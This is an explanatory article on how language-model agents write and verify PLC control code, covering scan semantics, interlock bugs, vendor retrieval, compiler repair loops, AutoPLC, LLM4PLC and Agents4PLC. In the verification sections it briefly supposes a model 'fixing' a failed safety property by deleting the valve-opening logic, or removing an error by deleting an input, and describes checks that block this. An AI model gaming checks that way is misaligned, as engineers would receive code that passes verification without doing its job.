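# Reliability of language-model agents in industrial control and PLC programming

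## How a PLC runs a program, and where an agent can go wrong

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a control program and sets outputs such as motors and valves. The American car industry introduced the first ones at the end of the 1960s to replace panels of hard-wired relays. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) lists oil pipelines, electric grids, manufacturing sites and nuclear power plants among the places that use PLCs.

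Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to write PLC programs and, in some experiments, to choose actions for a plant that is already running. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, notes that control logic directly affects the physical world, with risks to human life, the environment and production. How far anyone can rely on a model for this work depends partly on the model and partly on how its output is checked before it controls a machine.

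### The scan

A PLC runs its program in a loop, and each pass is called a scan. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes the steps of a scan. The controller first copies all its inputs into memory, then runs the program once from top to bottom using that fixed copy. It then transfers the results to the output modules, which drive the actuators. Finally, it handles network traffic, runs diagnostics and resets a watchdog timer to confirm a healthy scan. A scan typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds.

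Several things follow that a programmer used to ordinary software might not expect. A sensor that changes in the middle of a scan has no effect until the next one, and a pulse that begins and ends between two readings leaves no trace at all. An output that the program sets to true and then back to false within one scan never reaches the motor. The program also never finishes. In effect it is a function that the controller applies over and over:

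(outputs, new memory) = f(inputs, old memory)

A PLC with a 10-millisecond scan runs its program 360,000 times an hour. The values it keeps between scans are the difficult part, because the correct output can depend on inputs from many scans earlier.

### Languages and building blocks

The main standard for PLC languages is IEC 61131-3, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The current edition, IEC (2025), specifies one textual language, Structured Text (ST), and two graphical ones, ladder diagram and function block diagram. It also defines sequential function chart, a notation for organising a program internally. Older papers list five languages because the previous edition, IEC (2013), still included a second textual language, Instruction List.

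ST looks much like Pascal, with assignments, IF branches and loops. A ladder diagram is drawn like a relay circuit. Each horizontal rung has contacts, which test variables, and ends in a coil, which writes a variable. A function block diagram connects boxes through their inputs and outputs, and a sequential function chart shows steps and the conditions for moving from one to the next.

Research on language models has concentrated on ST because it is text. According to Dantas and colleagues, however, ladder diagram accounts for over 60% of the installed base in North American and Japanese manufacturing. A good score on ST is therefore little direct evidence of how well a model handles the notation that many plant engineers read every day.

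Engineers build PLC code in any language from program organization units (POUs), which are functions, function blocks and programs. *Formal Analysis of Networked PLC Controllers Interacting with Physical Environments* (2025) describes function blocks as callable objects that maintain an internal state. The standard example is a timer, such as the on-delay timer (TON), which switches its output on once its input has stayed true for a preset time. The program runs only once per scan, so the delay is a whole number of scans. In *K-ESBMC* (2026), an executable model of ladder semantics, a TON with preset PT and scan time Δt fires exactly PT/Δt scans, rounded up, after its input rises. With 20-millisecond scans, a 5-second preset takes 250 scans and a 50-millisecond preset takes three, or 60 milliseconds. The block updates only when the program calls it, so a call inside an IF branch can miss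 the input falling.

An interlock is logic that forbids an action unless stated conditions hold. For example, it can stop a boiler from heating without water, or a motor from running with the guard door open. Interlocks are usually trivial to code, but it is hard to know which ones a given machine needs.

### One motor, five scans

Take a conveyor motor with a start button, a stop button and a guard door. The inputs are Start, Stop and GuardClosed, and the output is Motor, which begins as false. In ST the logic needs two blocks:

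```
IF Start THEN
    Motor := TRUE;
END_IF;

IF Stop OR NOT GuardClosed THEN
    Motor := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

The table shows five scans of this program and of a version with the same two blocks in the opposite order. Stop is false in every scan.

| Scan | What happens | Start | GuardClosed | Motor, as written | Motor, blocks swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator presses Start | true | true | on | on |
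| 2 | Operator releases Start | false | true | on | on |
| 3 | Guard door opens | false | false | off | off |
| 4 | Operator presses Start, door still open | true | false | off | **on** |
| 5 | Operator releases Start | false | false | off | off |

In scan 2 neither condition is true, so no statement assigns a value to Motor, and it keeps its value from scan 1. Because this state carries over, the motor keeps running after the operator releases the button.

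The order of the blocks matters in scan 4. In the program as written, the first block sets Motor to true and the second sets it back to false before the output modules receive anything. If the blocks are swapped, the start block runs last and Motor stays true. The motor then turns with the door open for as long as someone holds the button, which at 10 milliseconds a scan could easily be fifty scans in a row. Both versions compile and contain the same statements, and they give the same result in the other four scans.

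People make this kind of mistake too. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) examines a stairwell-light program that ships with a commercial PLC board. Pressing a button should toggle the light. One coil sets the toggle variable if it is false, and the next coil resets it if it is true. Both can fire in a single scan because the second coil acts on the value the first has just written. As a result, the button can never turn the light on, and this fault is not apparent from the ladder diagram.

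The language model GPT-4o produced a similar bug when Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, asked it for a four-bit shift register. On each trigger, a shift register moves every bit one place along and takes a new bit in at the front. The safe way to do this is to copy from the back, so that each value is copied before it is overwritten. GPT-4o's program started at the front, so it copied the new bit into all four places in one scan. Shifting a 0 into 1111 gave 0000 instead of 0111. Two scans later a reset cleared everything, and the outputs were correct from then on.

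### Two jobs for an agent

A language model becomes an agent when the software around it lets it call tools such as a compiler or a simulator, passes the results back, and allows further attempts, usually up to a fixed number. A chatbot that only returns ST code is not an agent. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, their review of 88 publications. They require autonomous action towards a set objective, with the model inside the decision loop, and exclude systems that only generate text.

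Agents in this field do two different jobs. In the first, the agent does an engineer's work, turning a requirement into control code before the machine runs. The code is then fixed, so engineers can compile it, analyse it, run it repeatedly on made-up inputs and discard it without moving any machinery.

An agent can also work more like an operator, proposing actions to a plant that is already running. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) gives each module of a factory a tool server through which agents can call the module's skills. The agents compare the factory's expected state with its actual state, work out what failed and reroute production, without any pre-programmed failure handling. A bad action may happen only once, in a combination of circumstances that nobody tested, and any check has to happen after the agent proposes the action and before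 the plant executes it.

A language model is too slow to do this second job within the scan cycle, which a controller repeats within a tenth of a second. Henkel and colleagues found that inference latency and computing cost are among the limitations reported most often in the literature. In a skill-based design, the model therefore selects the next skill, and the module's own controller handles the fast control.

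### From ChatGPT trials to agents

The field began with people typing requests into ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT for PLC/DCS Control Logic Generation*, Koziolek, Gruener and Ashiwal (2023), who worked at the automation equipment maker ABB, gave GPT-4 100 prompts in ten categories, from textbook algorithms to interlocks. To their surprise, the model often produced correct ST syntax, but they compiled only selected answers and scored quality by their own judgement. One program used a data type and an operator that the standard lacks, and GPT-4 fixed both once the researchers pointed them out. A traffic-light program never lit its yellow lamp, which they attributed to a vague prompt. In 2024, Tran, Zhang and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in *Generating PLC Code with Universal Large Language Models*. They gave six models 21 tasks three times each and tested the results by hand in a PLC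 programming environment. GPT-4 got 28 of 63 programs right, and 36 after the researchers added variable names and rules against common errors to the prompts. Three of the six models got none right in the first round. Most of the errors were ones a compiler catches, such as unclosed control structures and print commands that PLCs do not have, though most models also struggled to use timers correctly.

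In the ABB trial, a person spotted the faults and asked for a correction, a step that the next systems automated. LLM4PLC (January 2024) fed errors from a compiler and a model checker back to the model, and Agents4PLC (October 2024) divided planning, coding, debugging and validation among several agents. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026), which presents a plant-aware programming agent, cites examples of how the field then spread, including programming copilots from Siemens and B&R Automation, and Spec2Control (October 2025), which generates control logic from written requirements and was evaluated across several plants. The number of publications has grown faster than use in factories. Of the 88 publications that Henkel and colleagues reviewed, 80 date from 2024 or 2025. They placed 66 at the stage of laboratory validation or demonstration and only eight at or near deployment.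 Their search ended in September 2025, so the review omits the past year's systems, and it covers logistics and energy as well as PLC work.

### Five questions about correctness

"Correct" can mean several things when a paper uses it to describe generated control code, and the swapped motor program shows how much those meanings differ.

The swapped program compiles, because a compiler finds misspelt keywords, missing declarations and mismatched types but has no information about guard doors. Agents now routinely repair the kinds of errors a compiler finds.

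Model checking tests whether a program satisfies a formal property, which is a precise statement about all of the program's behaviours. Here the property is that Motor is never true at the end of a scan in which GuardClosed is false. A model checker searches the program's possible states automatically. It can prove that the original order satisfies the property, and it finds that the swapped order violates it in a single scan, with Start pressed and the door open. The result covers only the properties someone wrote down. If the engineer had stated only that Motor is off whenever Stop is pressed and Start is not, the swapped program would have passed.

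To check whether the generated program gives the right outputs at each scan, the tester runs it beside a reference program, a trusted implementation of the same task, with the same inputs. Over the five scans in the table, the two programs disagree at scan 4. A tester would miss this difference by checking only the end of the run, or by never including a press of Start with the door open in the test inputs.

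The tests described so far check only variables, with no conveyor. A test on a simulated plant includes the conveyor, and it should check separately whether the plant reached the required state and whether it breached a safety constraint on the way. The swapped program could deliver every box to the right place and still fail on safety. When an agent acts on a running process, both questions arise before every action, and some designs add a validator, a component that accepts or rejects each proposed action.

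*Does it hold up in use?* Even in its original order, the motor program has a weakness that every earlier check could miss. If a worker wedges the start button down and opens the door to clear a jam, the motor starts as soon as the door is closed again. The door property still holds in every scan, and a reference program built from the same two blocks would behave identically. Code that responded only to a fresh press of Start would avoid the problem, but this was not part of the requirement.

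## Retrieval of vendor libraries and repair from compiler errors

Compiling is the easiest check to run on generated control code, and plain standard ST written by the strongest current models usually passes it. In September 2026 Chen and colleagues gave eight models 301 tasks, with no tools and one attempt at each. GPT-5.5's programs compiled on 96.7% of the tasks and Qwen3-Coder-Next's on 69.1%, and the average across the eight models was 84.9%. The compile rate fell from 90.8% on tasks where the reference program had 20 lines or fewer to 72.7% where it had more than 80.

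That trial used Matiec, an open-source compiler for the standard language. An engineer's code has to compile with the controller manufacturer's own compiler, which is much harder. Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025), in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, tested 100 requests in GX Works3, the programming environment for Mitsubishi Electric's controllers. Even with a chance to correct its errors, GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting produced a program that compiled in 56% of cases. The two trials used different tasks and models, so the vendor's dialect may not explain the whole gap.

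### Little code to learn from, and many dialects

Models learn a programming language mostly from public code, but manufacturers treat control programs as trade secrets. *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model* (Zhang and de Sousa, 2025) lists the datasets used in ten earlier studies. Six of the datasets have about a hundred examples or fewer, and the largest, with about 14,000 ladder programs, is private.

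Vendors also differ where the standard allows it. *AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two implementations of a first-in, first-out queue. The Beckhoff version is object-oriented, with pointers and an Enqueue method. The Siemens version is procedural and relies on a proprietary data type, Variant, and the MOVE_BLK_VARIANT instruction. In GX Works3, engineers register variables in a separate label editor, and the compiler rejects program text that contains variable declarations, so Kersting and colleagues had to build a converter that moves the declarations a model generates into the editor.

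Vendors also add their own function blocks and instructions, and Siemens alone adds hundreds. When Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write functions from a library for CODESYS, a programming environment that many hardware makers use, it averaged 0.05 faulty calls per program, such as calls to instructions that do not exist or calls with the wrong parameters. On a Siemens library it averaged 2.12. The two compilers count errors slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference. In standard ST such errors are rare. Chen and colleagues examined the first error message in each of 146 failed builds and found that only four concerned a block's interface, while more than half concerned malformed statements or declarations.

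### What retrieval adds to the prompt

Retrieval supplies knowledge the model lacks. Before the model writes anything, a search program finds the entries in a prepared library that are closest to the request and pastes them into the prompt. An engineer can add support for a new function block by adding its documentation to the library, without changing the model. Kersting and colleagues' library holds definitions of the controller's function blocks, manual excerpts with syntax rules and reserved words, and examples from users and earlier projects.

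The search usually compares embeddings, lists of numbers that an auxiliary model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This method does not work very well on PLC manuals. For example, Mitsubishi's instruction ZPUSHP is the variant of ZPUSH that acts only on a rising edge, but the printed descriptions are too short and generic to distinguish them. Kersting and colleagues therefore had a model write longer descriptions that explain what each suffix means.

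The closest entries may also be near copies of one another. *Multi-Hardware Benchmarking of Open-Source Large Language Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests retrieval on the discontinued language Instruction List, for Mitsubishi's FX series. Its library has 285 questions with answers, and 60 of them are traffic-light programs that differ only in their timer constants. A prompt with three copies of one traffic light would waste two of its three places. The search therefore picks examples one at a time, and each time takes the entry d with the highest value of

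0.5 × sim(q, d) − 0.5 × max sim(d, s)

where q is the request, s runs over the examples already chosen, and sim is the similarity of two embeddings. The second term marks an entry down for resembling something already in the prompt. The finished prompt tells the model to answer from the reference examples, gives three questions with their programs, and ends with the new question.

Each kind of entry prevents a different error. A solved case in the right dialect shows the model which keywords and brackets the compiler accepts. A block's signature gives the names and types of its parameters, and the instruction manual lists which instructions exist. With retrieval, GPT-5's compilation rate in GX Works3 rose from 56% to 87%, and the share of programs that compiled at the first attempt rose from 31% to 73%. A small local model without special training improved only from 23% to 25%.

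### How an error message gets back to the model

The errors that remain go through a repair loop. Software around the model submits the program to the compiler, then returns the diagnostics to the model with the code and a request for a correction. Kersting and colleagues pass on the compiler's messages word for word, because vendors format them differently and the model can interpret them without a parser. Their prompt also tells the model not to change the working parts of the code.

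The order of repair matters because one mistake can produce a whole page of messages. Suppose a program gives a timer an initial value that the compiler does not accept:

```
VAR
    Delay : TON := 5;
END_VAR

Delay(IN := Start, PT := T#5s);
Motor := Delay.Q;
```

The declaration fails, so the compiler has no variable called Delay and may report both later lines as uses of an undefined identifier. A model that starts from those two messages might rename the variable or declare a second timer without fixing the original declaration. Yang and colleagues have the model repair declaration errors first, a practice they took from engineers. The model returns patches for the faulty lines instead of a whole new program, so it is less likely to break working code.

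The repair loop ends when the program compiles or reaches a limit. Yang and colleagues allow three rounds. Kersting and colleagues allow three compilation attempts, which means two repairs, and also stop if the compilation server times out. Chen and colleagues allow one repair request per program in their own generator. They keep the original unless the new version both compiles and preserves the required inputs and outputs, so a model cannot remove an error by deleting the input that causes it. Their generator raised the average compilation rate from 84.9% to 94.9%, though some of that gain must come from writing five candidates for each task.

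This kind of repair loop depends on the compiler being right. Yang and colleagues ran Fakih and colleagues' LLM4PLC with GPT-4o and without its human engineer. On CODESYS tasks, 30.7% of its programs compiled, compared with 35.5% for GPT-4o alone. They attribute this partly to the Matiec compiler, which sometimes rejected correct code and led the model to make unnecessary repairs.

A program can also compile without performing its intended task. Some programs in the Mitsubishi trial declared a function block but never called it, which the compiler accepts. Kersting and colleagues counted these as failures, but still found compiled programs with empty arrays and misplaced functions.

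### AutoPLC

AutoPLC, which Yang and colleagues developed at Beihang University with a co-author at Siemens, combines retrieval and repair. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so its absolute scores matter less today than how its parts compare.

The system keeps two libraries for each vendor. One documents the vendor's functions, with parameters and examples. It also includes a summary, typical uses and keywords that GPT-4o wrote for each function. The other library contains solved cases, each with its requirement, plan, code and the functions the code calls.

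The model begins each task by planning, first classifying the task as process control or general computing. For process control, the plan describes the system's states and what moves it from one to another. For general computing, it lists ordinary steps. The plan is in plain language because models tended to copy pseudocode into the program, where it was not valid ST.

The next stage is case retrieval. An embedding search proposes five solved cases, and the model keeps the three it rates as most useful.

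AutoPLC then recommends functions, using each step of the plan as a search query because a requirement rarely shares many words with the manual entry for the instruction it needs. It adds functions that handle the task's special data types and functions that the three retrieved cases call. The model then reviews up to 15 candidates at a time and discards those that do not fit.

In the last stage, the model writes the code from all this material, and the repair loop starts. AutoPLC compiles Siemens programs with Siemens' compiler, which it reaches through Openness, the programming interface of the engineering software TIA Portal. It compiles the other programs in CODESYS, so in both cases the diagnostics are the ones an engineer would get.

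Yang and colleagues assembled 914 tasks to test it. Of these, 718 come from OSCAT (an open-source function library for CODESYS), 151 come from a Siemens library of general functions, and 45 are process-control problems from a Siemens programming competition. The table shows the share of tasks whose program compiled.

| | OSCAT (CODESYS) | Siemens library | Siemens competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 57.7% | 15.2% | 26.7% |
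| AutoPLC | 92.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| AutoPLC without planning | 87.1% | 91.4% | 86.7% |
| AutoPLC without case retrieval | 85.1% | 60.3% | 73.3% |
| AutoPLC without function recommendation | 87.9% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| AutoPLC without compiler repair | 84.8% | 66.2% | 64.4% |

A task cost $0.13 on average and took 52 seconds. Kersting and colleagues quote a compilation rate of 60% for AutoPLC, but they cite the December 2024 version.

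Retrieved cases and compiler repair help most with the Siemens dialect, where the bare model is weakest. Without the cases, the rate falls by 32 points on the Siemens library and by 8 on OSCAT. Part of this benefit may be overstated, because the solved cases come from the same libraries as the test tasks. Yang and colleagues excluded a case only if its name contained the task's name or vice versa, so a very similar case with a different name could still reach the prompt. They reply that engineers' own archives also contain many similar cases. That is fair for routine work, but it doesn't show how well AutoPLC would do on a machine unlike anything in the archive.

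Tests were also run on programs for 71 OSCAT tasks where both AutoPLC and MapCoder, a general-purpose coding system, had produced code that compiled. AutoPLC passed all the tests on 35 tasks and MapCoder on 34, so the vendor libraries gave AutoPLC almost no further advantage once its code compiled.

Five specialists read and rated a sample of the programs. Three were automation engineers with two and a half to eight years of experience, and two were doctoral candidates in the field. On a five-point scale, the 41 programs that had compiled averaged 4.18 for correctness, 4.28 for coding standards, 4.19 for ease of modification and 4.53 for safety. The 24 that had not compiled still scored between 4.3 and 4.9 for usefulness, depending on the dataset. The reviewers' comments are more informative than the averages. The engineer with seven years' experience accepted seven of ten programs and pointed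 out that one should have returned an error for a zero or negative frequency. Another reviewer objected to an interlock between a motor's forward and reverse directions. The program used the buttons to determine the motor's state, but a relay takes time to switch, so the motor's actual state can briefly differ from the one the buttons indicate.

AutoPLC's design does not transfer automatically to other tools. Chen and colleagues adapted it to their own benchmark, replacing CODESYS with Matiec and the online library with a local keyword search. With this version, 72.3% of the programs compiled, a lower share than when the same eight models answered the prompt directly. This suggests that much of AutoPLC's performance depends on having a library and a compiler that match, though the adaptation is not a fair test of the original. *PLCWorld* (2026) tests another adaptation, with GPT-5.5, in simulated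 plants.

### Training on compiler feedback

Before 2025, when general models were much worse at ST, a group at Siemens tried using compiler feedback to train a model. In *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback*, Haag, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) started with Phi-3, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, and first trained it on about 1,300 ST examples, most of them Python exercises that GPT-4 had converted to ST.

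The model then went through nine rounds of direct preference optimisation, a different training method that uses pairs of outputs to make a model more likely to write the preferred one. In each round, the model wrote 15 programs per task. An open-source compiler called Rusty identified the programs that compiled, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these did what the task required. If none compiled, GPT-3.5 judged the whole batch. The researchers then paired every accepted program with every rejected one for training. The method needs no correct solution to the task and no human to label the results.

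The compilation rate rose from 7% to about 70%, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5. The share of programs that compiled and that GPT-4 rated correct reached only about 39%, and nobody ran the programs.

Kersting and colleagues later trained a model of similar size, DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite, on examples that GPT-4.1 had written and GX Works3 had compiled. Its code compiled 73% of the time without retrieval and 86% with it, almost matching GPT-5. The model needs only about 10 GB of memory, which makes it attractive to companies that will not send their control code to a cloud provider. Users still preferred GPT-4.1 with retrieval, even though its code compiled less often. The smaller model's logic was often incoherent, and after training it could no longer explain its code.

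### Ladder diagrams, function charts and Instruction List

In 2024, language models could barely write programs in the graphical languages. Zhang and de Sousa (2024) asked GPT-4 to draw programs using text characters in *Exploring LLM Support for Generating IEC 61131-3 Graphic Language Programs*. It produced no correct ladder diagram, even for starting and stopping a motor, and it invented symbols that are not in the standard. It drew correct sequential function charts for two of three simple cases, but repeating a prompt could give a wrong answer.

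In later work, models write diagrams in their underlying file format. *Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models* (June 2026) compares ST and function block diagrams generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Grok V3, and imports the results into CODESYS. The diagrams remained more error-prone than ST because the model has to keep many connections and cross-references consistent.

Research on generating sequential function charts is more advanced. Working at Bosch, Glick, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025) used 2,390 charts from 34 manufacturing projects in *LLM4SFC*. Engineering tools exchange these charts as long XML files full of bookkeeping data, so they had models write a much shorter list that gives each step, its ST code, the steps that can follow and the condition for each. A conventional program expands the list into XML and works out the branches, treating steps that follow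 on the same condition as parallel and steps with different conditions as alternatives. While the model writes, the software blocks any token that would break the list format.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4.1 generated ten charts per request, and 99.3% of o3-mini's and 96.7% of GPT-4.1's were valid. Open models generated five per request, of which between 66% and 82% were valid. Without the token filter, the open models' success rate fell from about 70% to about 15%. A parser checked the ST inside the charts, which is a weaker test than a build in a vendor's tool.

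Zhang and de Sousa (2025) trained GPT-4o mini to convert ladder logic into sequential function charts, which are easier for a maintenance engineer to follow. Converting charts into ladder logic follows fixed rules, so they generated random charts, converted each one, and trained the model on 100 of the resulting pairs. The trained model converted 79% of a mixed test set correctly, compared with 14% for the model given only examples in the prompt. On charts with parallel branches but no alternative ones, it reached 91%. The charts had no actions and no real inputs or outputs, so working ladder programs would be harder to convert.

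The 2026 Mitsubishi benchmark tested ten open models on Instruction List with and without retrieval. Retrieval raised every model's pass rate, by between 6.7 and 61.1 percentage points. The best model, Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters, went from 70.9% to 95.8%, while a Qwen2.5 coding model with only 7 billion went from 24.2% to 85.3%. The retrieval library consisted of the same 285 questions used for testing, minus the one being answered, so the 60 traffic-light questions could serve as examples for each other. No open compiler exists for this dialect, and the pass rates come from a purpose-built syntax checker. Llama 3.3, though much larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored only 14.7% with retrieval. Most of its rejected answers opened with a sentence such as "To design the traffic light control logic", and the checker parsed "To" as the instruction TO, which needs four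 operands.

*Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* covers Instruction List as well as ST. It compares 21 ways of wording a prompt on 25 tasks with DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and finds that prompt structure mattered more than the choice of model. Its near-perfect scores are weak evidence that the programs would build, because two other language models cross-checked the syntax.

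Ladder programs also need translating when a plant changes supplier. Rockwell and Siemens both support ladder diagrams, but they store them in different formats and represent branches differently. *Ladder Logic Translation using Large Language Models in Industrial Automation* (Ogundare, Ekpo and Wiggins, 2026) describes a system that first parses the Rockwell file into a neutral structure of tasks, routines and rungs. A fine-tuned model translates each rung, with fragments of the Siemens format in its prompt, and fixed rules then repair common faults. As a check, the model also describes the rung in words and produces a second translation from that description. If the two translations differ too much, the system rejects the output.

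For one shift-register program, 396 of 437 elements (90.6%) were correct. The hierarchy of tasks and routines was entirely correct, as were 58 of 64 rungs. Branches had the lowest accuracy, at 35 of 41. Ogundare and colleagues do not name the model or report whether the result compiled. Someone would still have to find the 41 faulty elements, and because rungs run in order, an error in one can affect later ones.

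### What a successful build establishes

A build in the vendor's own tool checks syntax, declarations and types, as any compiler does. It also confirms that every block the program calls exists in that dialect and accepts the parameters it receives. This is useful because a program must build before anyone can test it.

A program can pass every compiler check and still be wrong for the machine it controls. In an example from the Mitsubishi benchmark, the start button is on input X0 but the program reads X1, and it passes because both inputs exist. A timer set to 10 seconds instead of one would also pass, and no compiler could have raised the reviewer's objection about the slow relay. In Chen and colleagues' trial, about one in eight of the programs that compiled failed when run beside a reference program.

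## Formal verification of generated code

A test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, whereas a model checker searches for any sequence of inputs that would make the program violate a formal property. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, developed an open-source tool for this called PLCverif and has used it on safety-critical control programs since 2019. According to Dantas and colleagues, PLCverif found safety violations in an accelerator's beam interlock that manual review had missed.

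Model checking also suits code from a language model because, when a property fails, the tool returns the inputs that caused the failure. The language model can use these inputs to repair the program, much as it uses compiler messages.

### From program to verdict

The model checker first needs the program as a set of states and transitions. A state is one combination of the values the program keeps between scans. A transition is one complete scan, which takes the program from one state to the next depending on the inputs. PLCverif automatically translates programs written in Structured Control Language (SCL), Siemens' dialect of ST, into this form. Dantas and colleagues' own tool, ESBMC-PLC+, turns the program into an endless loop. Each pass picks arbitrary values for all the inputs, runs the program once and tests the property.

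This model does not include the plant. Unless an engineer adds assumptions about the plant's behavior, a tank in the model can be full in one scan and empty in the next, so some of the failures a checker reports may be physically impossible.

The property should apply only at the end of a scan. The conveyor program briefly set Motor to true with the guard door open, but the motor never received that value. General-purpose checkers would report a violation because they step through a program one statement at a time. A set of *benchmarks for the verification of safety and security properties* of PLC programs therefore adds an end-of-cycle variable to each property to restrict the test to completed scans.

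The next step is to write the requirement as a formula, often in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. For a PLC, each time step is one scan. In the table, p and q stand for statements about variables, such as "the fill valve is open".

| Formula | Read as | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | not p | p is false in this scan |
| p ∧ q | p and q | both are true in this scan |
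| p ∨ q | p or q | at least one is true in this scan |
| p → q | if p, then q | q is true in this scan, or p is false |
| G p | always p | p is true in this scan and every later one |
| F p | eventually p | p is true in this scan or some later one |
| X p | next p | p is true in the next scan |
| p U q | p until q | q becomes true at some point, and p is true in every scan before that |

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), which concerns another specification language, uses the standard distinction between safety and liveness. A safety invariant must hold in every reachable state, so its formula begins with G (written □ in some texts). A liveness property requires something to happen eventually and uses F. Liveness is often too weak for a machine because F sets no deadline, so a pump that starts far too late still satisfies the property.

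Engineers don't always have to write the formulas for verification themselves. ESBMC-PLC, the predecessor of ESBMC-PLC+, offers templates for five kinds of property, including mutual exclusion and response. PLCverif works with FRET, a tool that translates structured English sentences into formulas.

The simplest search starts from the initial state, applies every combination of inputs, and does the same for each new state until no more appear. Practical tools avoid listing the states one by one. The model checker nuXmv, which PLCverif can call, can store whole sets of states in a compressed form called a binary decision diagram. PLCverif's default checker, CBMC, does bounded model checking. It writes k successive scans as one large formula and uses a solver to look for inputs that violate the property. If none exist, the program satisfies the property for k scans, which is one second of operation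 if k = 100 and each scan takes 10 milliseconds.

ESBMC-PLC+ uses k-induction to remove this limit. It shows that no violation occurs in the first k scans, and that any k consecutive scans without a violation are followed by another scan without one. Together, these results rule out a violation in any scan.

The search can end with a proof or with a counterexample, which lists the inputs scan by scan up to the violation. It can also end without a verdict if the tool runs out of time or cannot translate part of the program. Induction sometimes fails because the property would break only from a state the program can never reach.

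### Two valves on a tank

Suppose an engineer asks a model to control a tank with a fill valve and a drain valve. Each valve has a button, and two sensors detect when the tank is full or empty. The valves must never be open at the same time. The model writes this program, in which true means open:

```
IF FillButton AND NOT Drain THEN
    Fill := TRUE;
END_IF;

IF DrainButton AND NOT FillButton THEN
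    Drain := TRUE;
END_IF;

IF TankFull THEN
    Fill := FALSE;
END_IF;

IF TankEmpty THEN
    Drain := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

The program compiles, and both opening blocks appear to contain an interlock. Its state consists of Fill and Drain, which both start as false. The four blocks reduce to two equations, where a prime marks the value after the scan:

Fill′ = (Fill ∨ (FillButton ∧ ¬Drain)) ∧ ¬TankFull

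Drain′ = (Drain ∨ (DrainButton ∧ ¬FillButton)) ∧ ¬TankEmpty

The safety property is:

G ¬(Fill ∧ Drain)

One scan is not enough to violate it. The fill valve opens only while its button is pressed, and the drain valve opens only while that same button is released. With two scans, the checker finds a counterexample:

| Scan | FillButton | DrainButton | TankFull | TankEmpty | Fill | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
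| Start | – | – | – | – | closed | closed |
| 1 | true | false | false | false | open | closed |
| 2 | false | true | false | false | **open** | **open** |

An operator starts filling the tank, releases the button and then presses the other button. The second block checks the fill button when it should check the fill valve, which is still open. A tester who tried each button separately from a fresh start would miss this fault.

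The repair changes one word:

```
IF DrainButton AND NOT Fill THEN
    Drain := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

The program can now reach only three states: both valves closed, only Fill open, or only Drain open. Each state can occur with any of the 16 input combinations, so a full search covers 48 cases, and none opens both valves. Induction gives the same result. Each opening block can open its valve only when the other is shut, and the last two blocks can only close valves, so a scan that starts with at most one valve open also ends that way.

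A program that never opened either valve would also satisfy this property. A model could therefore "repair" the fault by deleting the opening blocks. A further property rules this out for the fill valve:

G (¬Drain → X ((FillButton ∧ ¬TankFull) → Fill))

If the drain valve is closed after one scan, pressing the fill button in the next scan must open the fill valve, unless the tank is full.

### LLM4PLC

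Fakih and colleagues at Siemens and the University of California, Irvine, introduced LLM4PLC in January 2024. They believed it was the first system to connect a language model to external code verifiers in a repair loop.

The engineer describes the plant in ordinary language. The model drafts a plan with function declarations and a finite state machine in which each state performs a single operation, and then writes the program. Matiec checks the grammar and compiles the code, and the pipeline returns one compiler error at a time. The model also translates the plant's constraints into SMV, the input language of nuXmv. If nuXmv finds a violation, the pipeline returns the result to the model, and the engineer can give feedback.

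The paper shows one such correction on a small training factory. The plan required the red button to start a cycle only if the robot arm was empty. The first program checked only the button, but the version corrected after the compiler and nuXmv checks also required the arm to be empty.

Fakih and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Code Llama 7B and 34B, using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged. For each large weight matrix, it trains a pair of small matrices, called an adapter, and adds their product to the original. They used 636 OSCAT library programs that compiled, 596 for training and 40 for testing. They trained one set of adapters to complete programs cut off at random and another to fix programs from which they had deleted lines until the code stopped compiling.

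The paper's best-known result is a rise from 47% to 72% in "generation success rate", which measures how often the generated code compiles. Code Llama 34B produced code that compiled for 29 of the 40 test files when used with adapters, a sample program in the prompt and compiler feedback. The paper does not give the share of programs that passed nuXmv. A panel of PLC programmers rated correctness on a ten-point scale, and GPT-4's average rose from 2.25 to 7.75 with the pipeline.

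The team also ran verified code for the training factory's high-bay warehouse on real hardware. Team members took 12 hours on average to write that program by hand. The pipeline took six minutes, after a one-off 32 hours to prepare the fine-tuned models.

The language model writes both the program and the SMV description, which is a weakness of the design because the two can differ and a proof from nuXmv applies only to the description. In the tank example, the model could write NOT Fill in the SMV and NOT FillButton in the ST. nuXmv would then prove that the valves never open together, even though the program on the controller could still open both.

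### Agents4PLC

*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by verifying the code itself. PLCverif translates the generated program by fixed rules, so a proof applies to the program the model wrote, provided the translator is correct.

In Agents4PLC, a retrieval agent finds relevant documentation, a planning agent breaks the task into steps, and a coding agent writes the Structured Text. A debugging agent deals with compiler errors. Once the program compiles, a validation agent runs PLCverif on it. If a property fails, the coding agent receives the failure and revises the program, which must compile again before PLCverif can recheck it.

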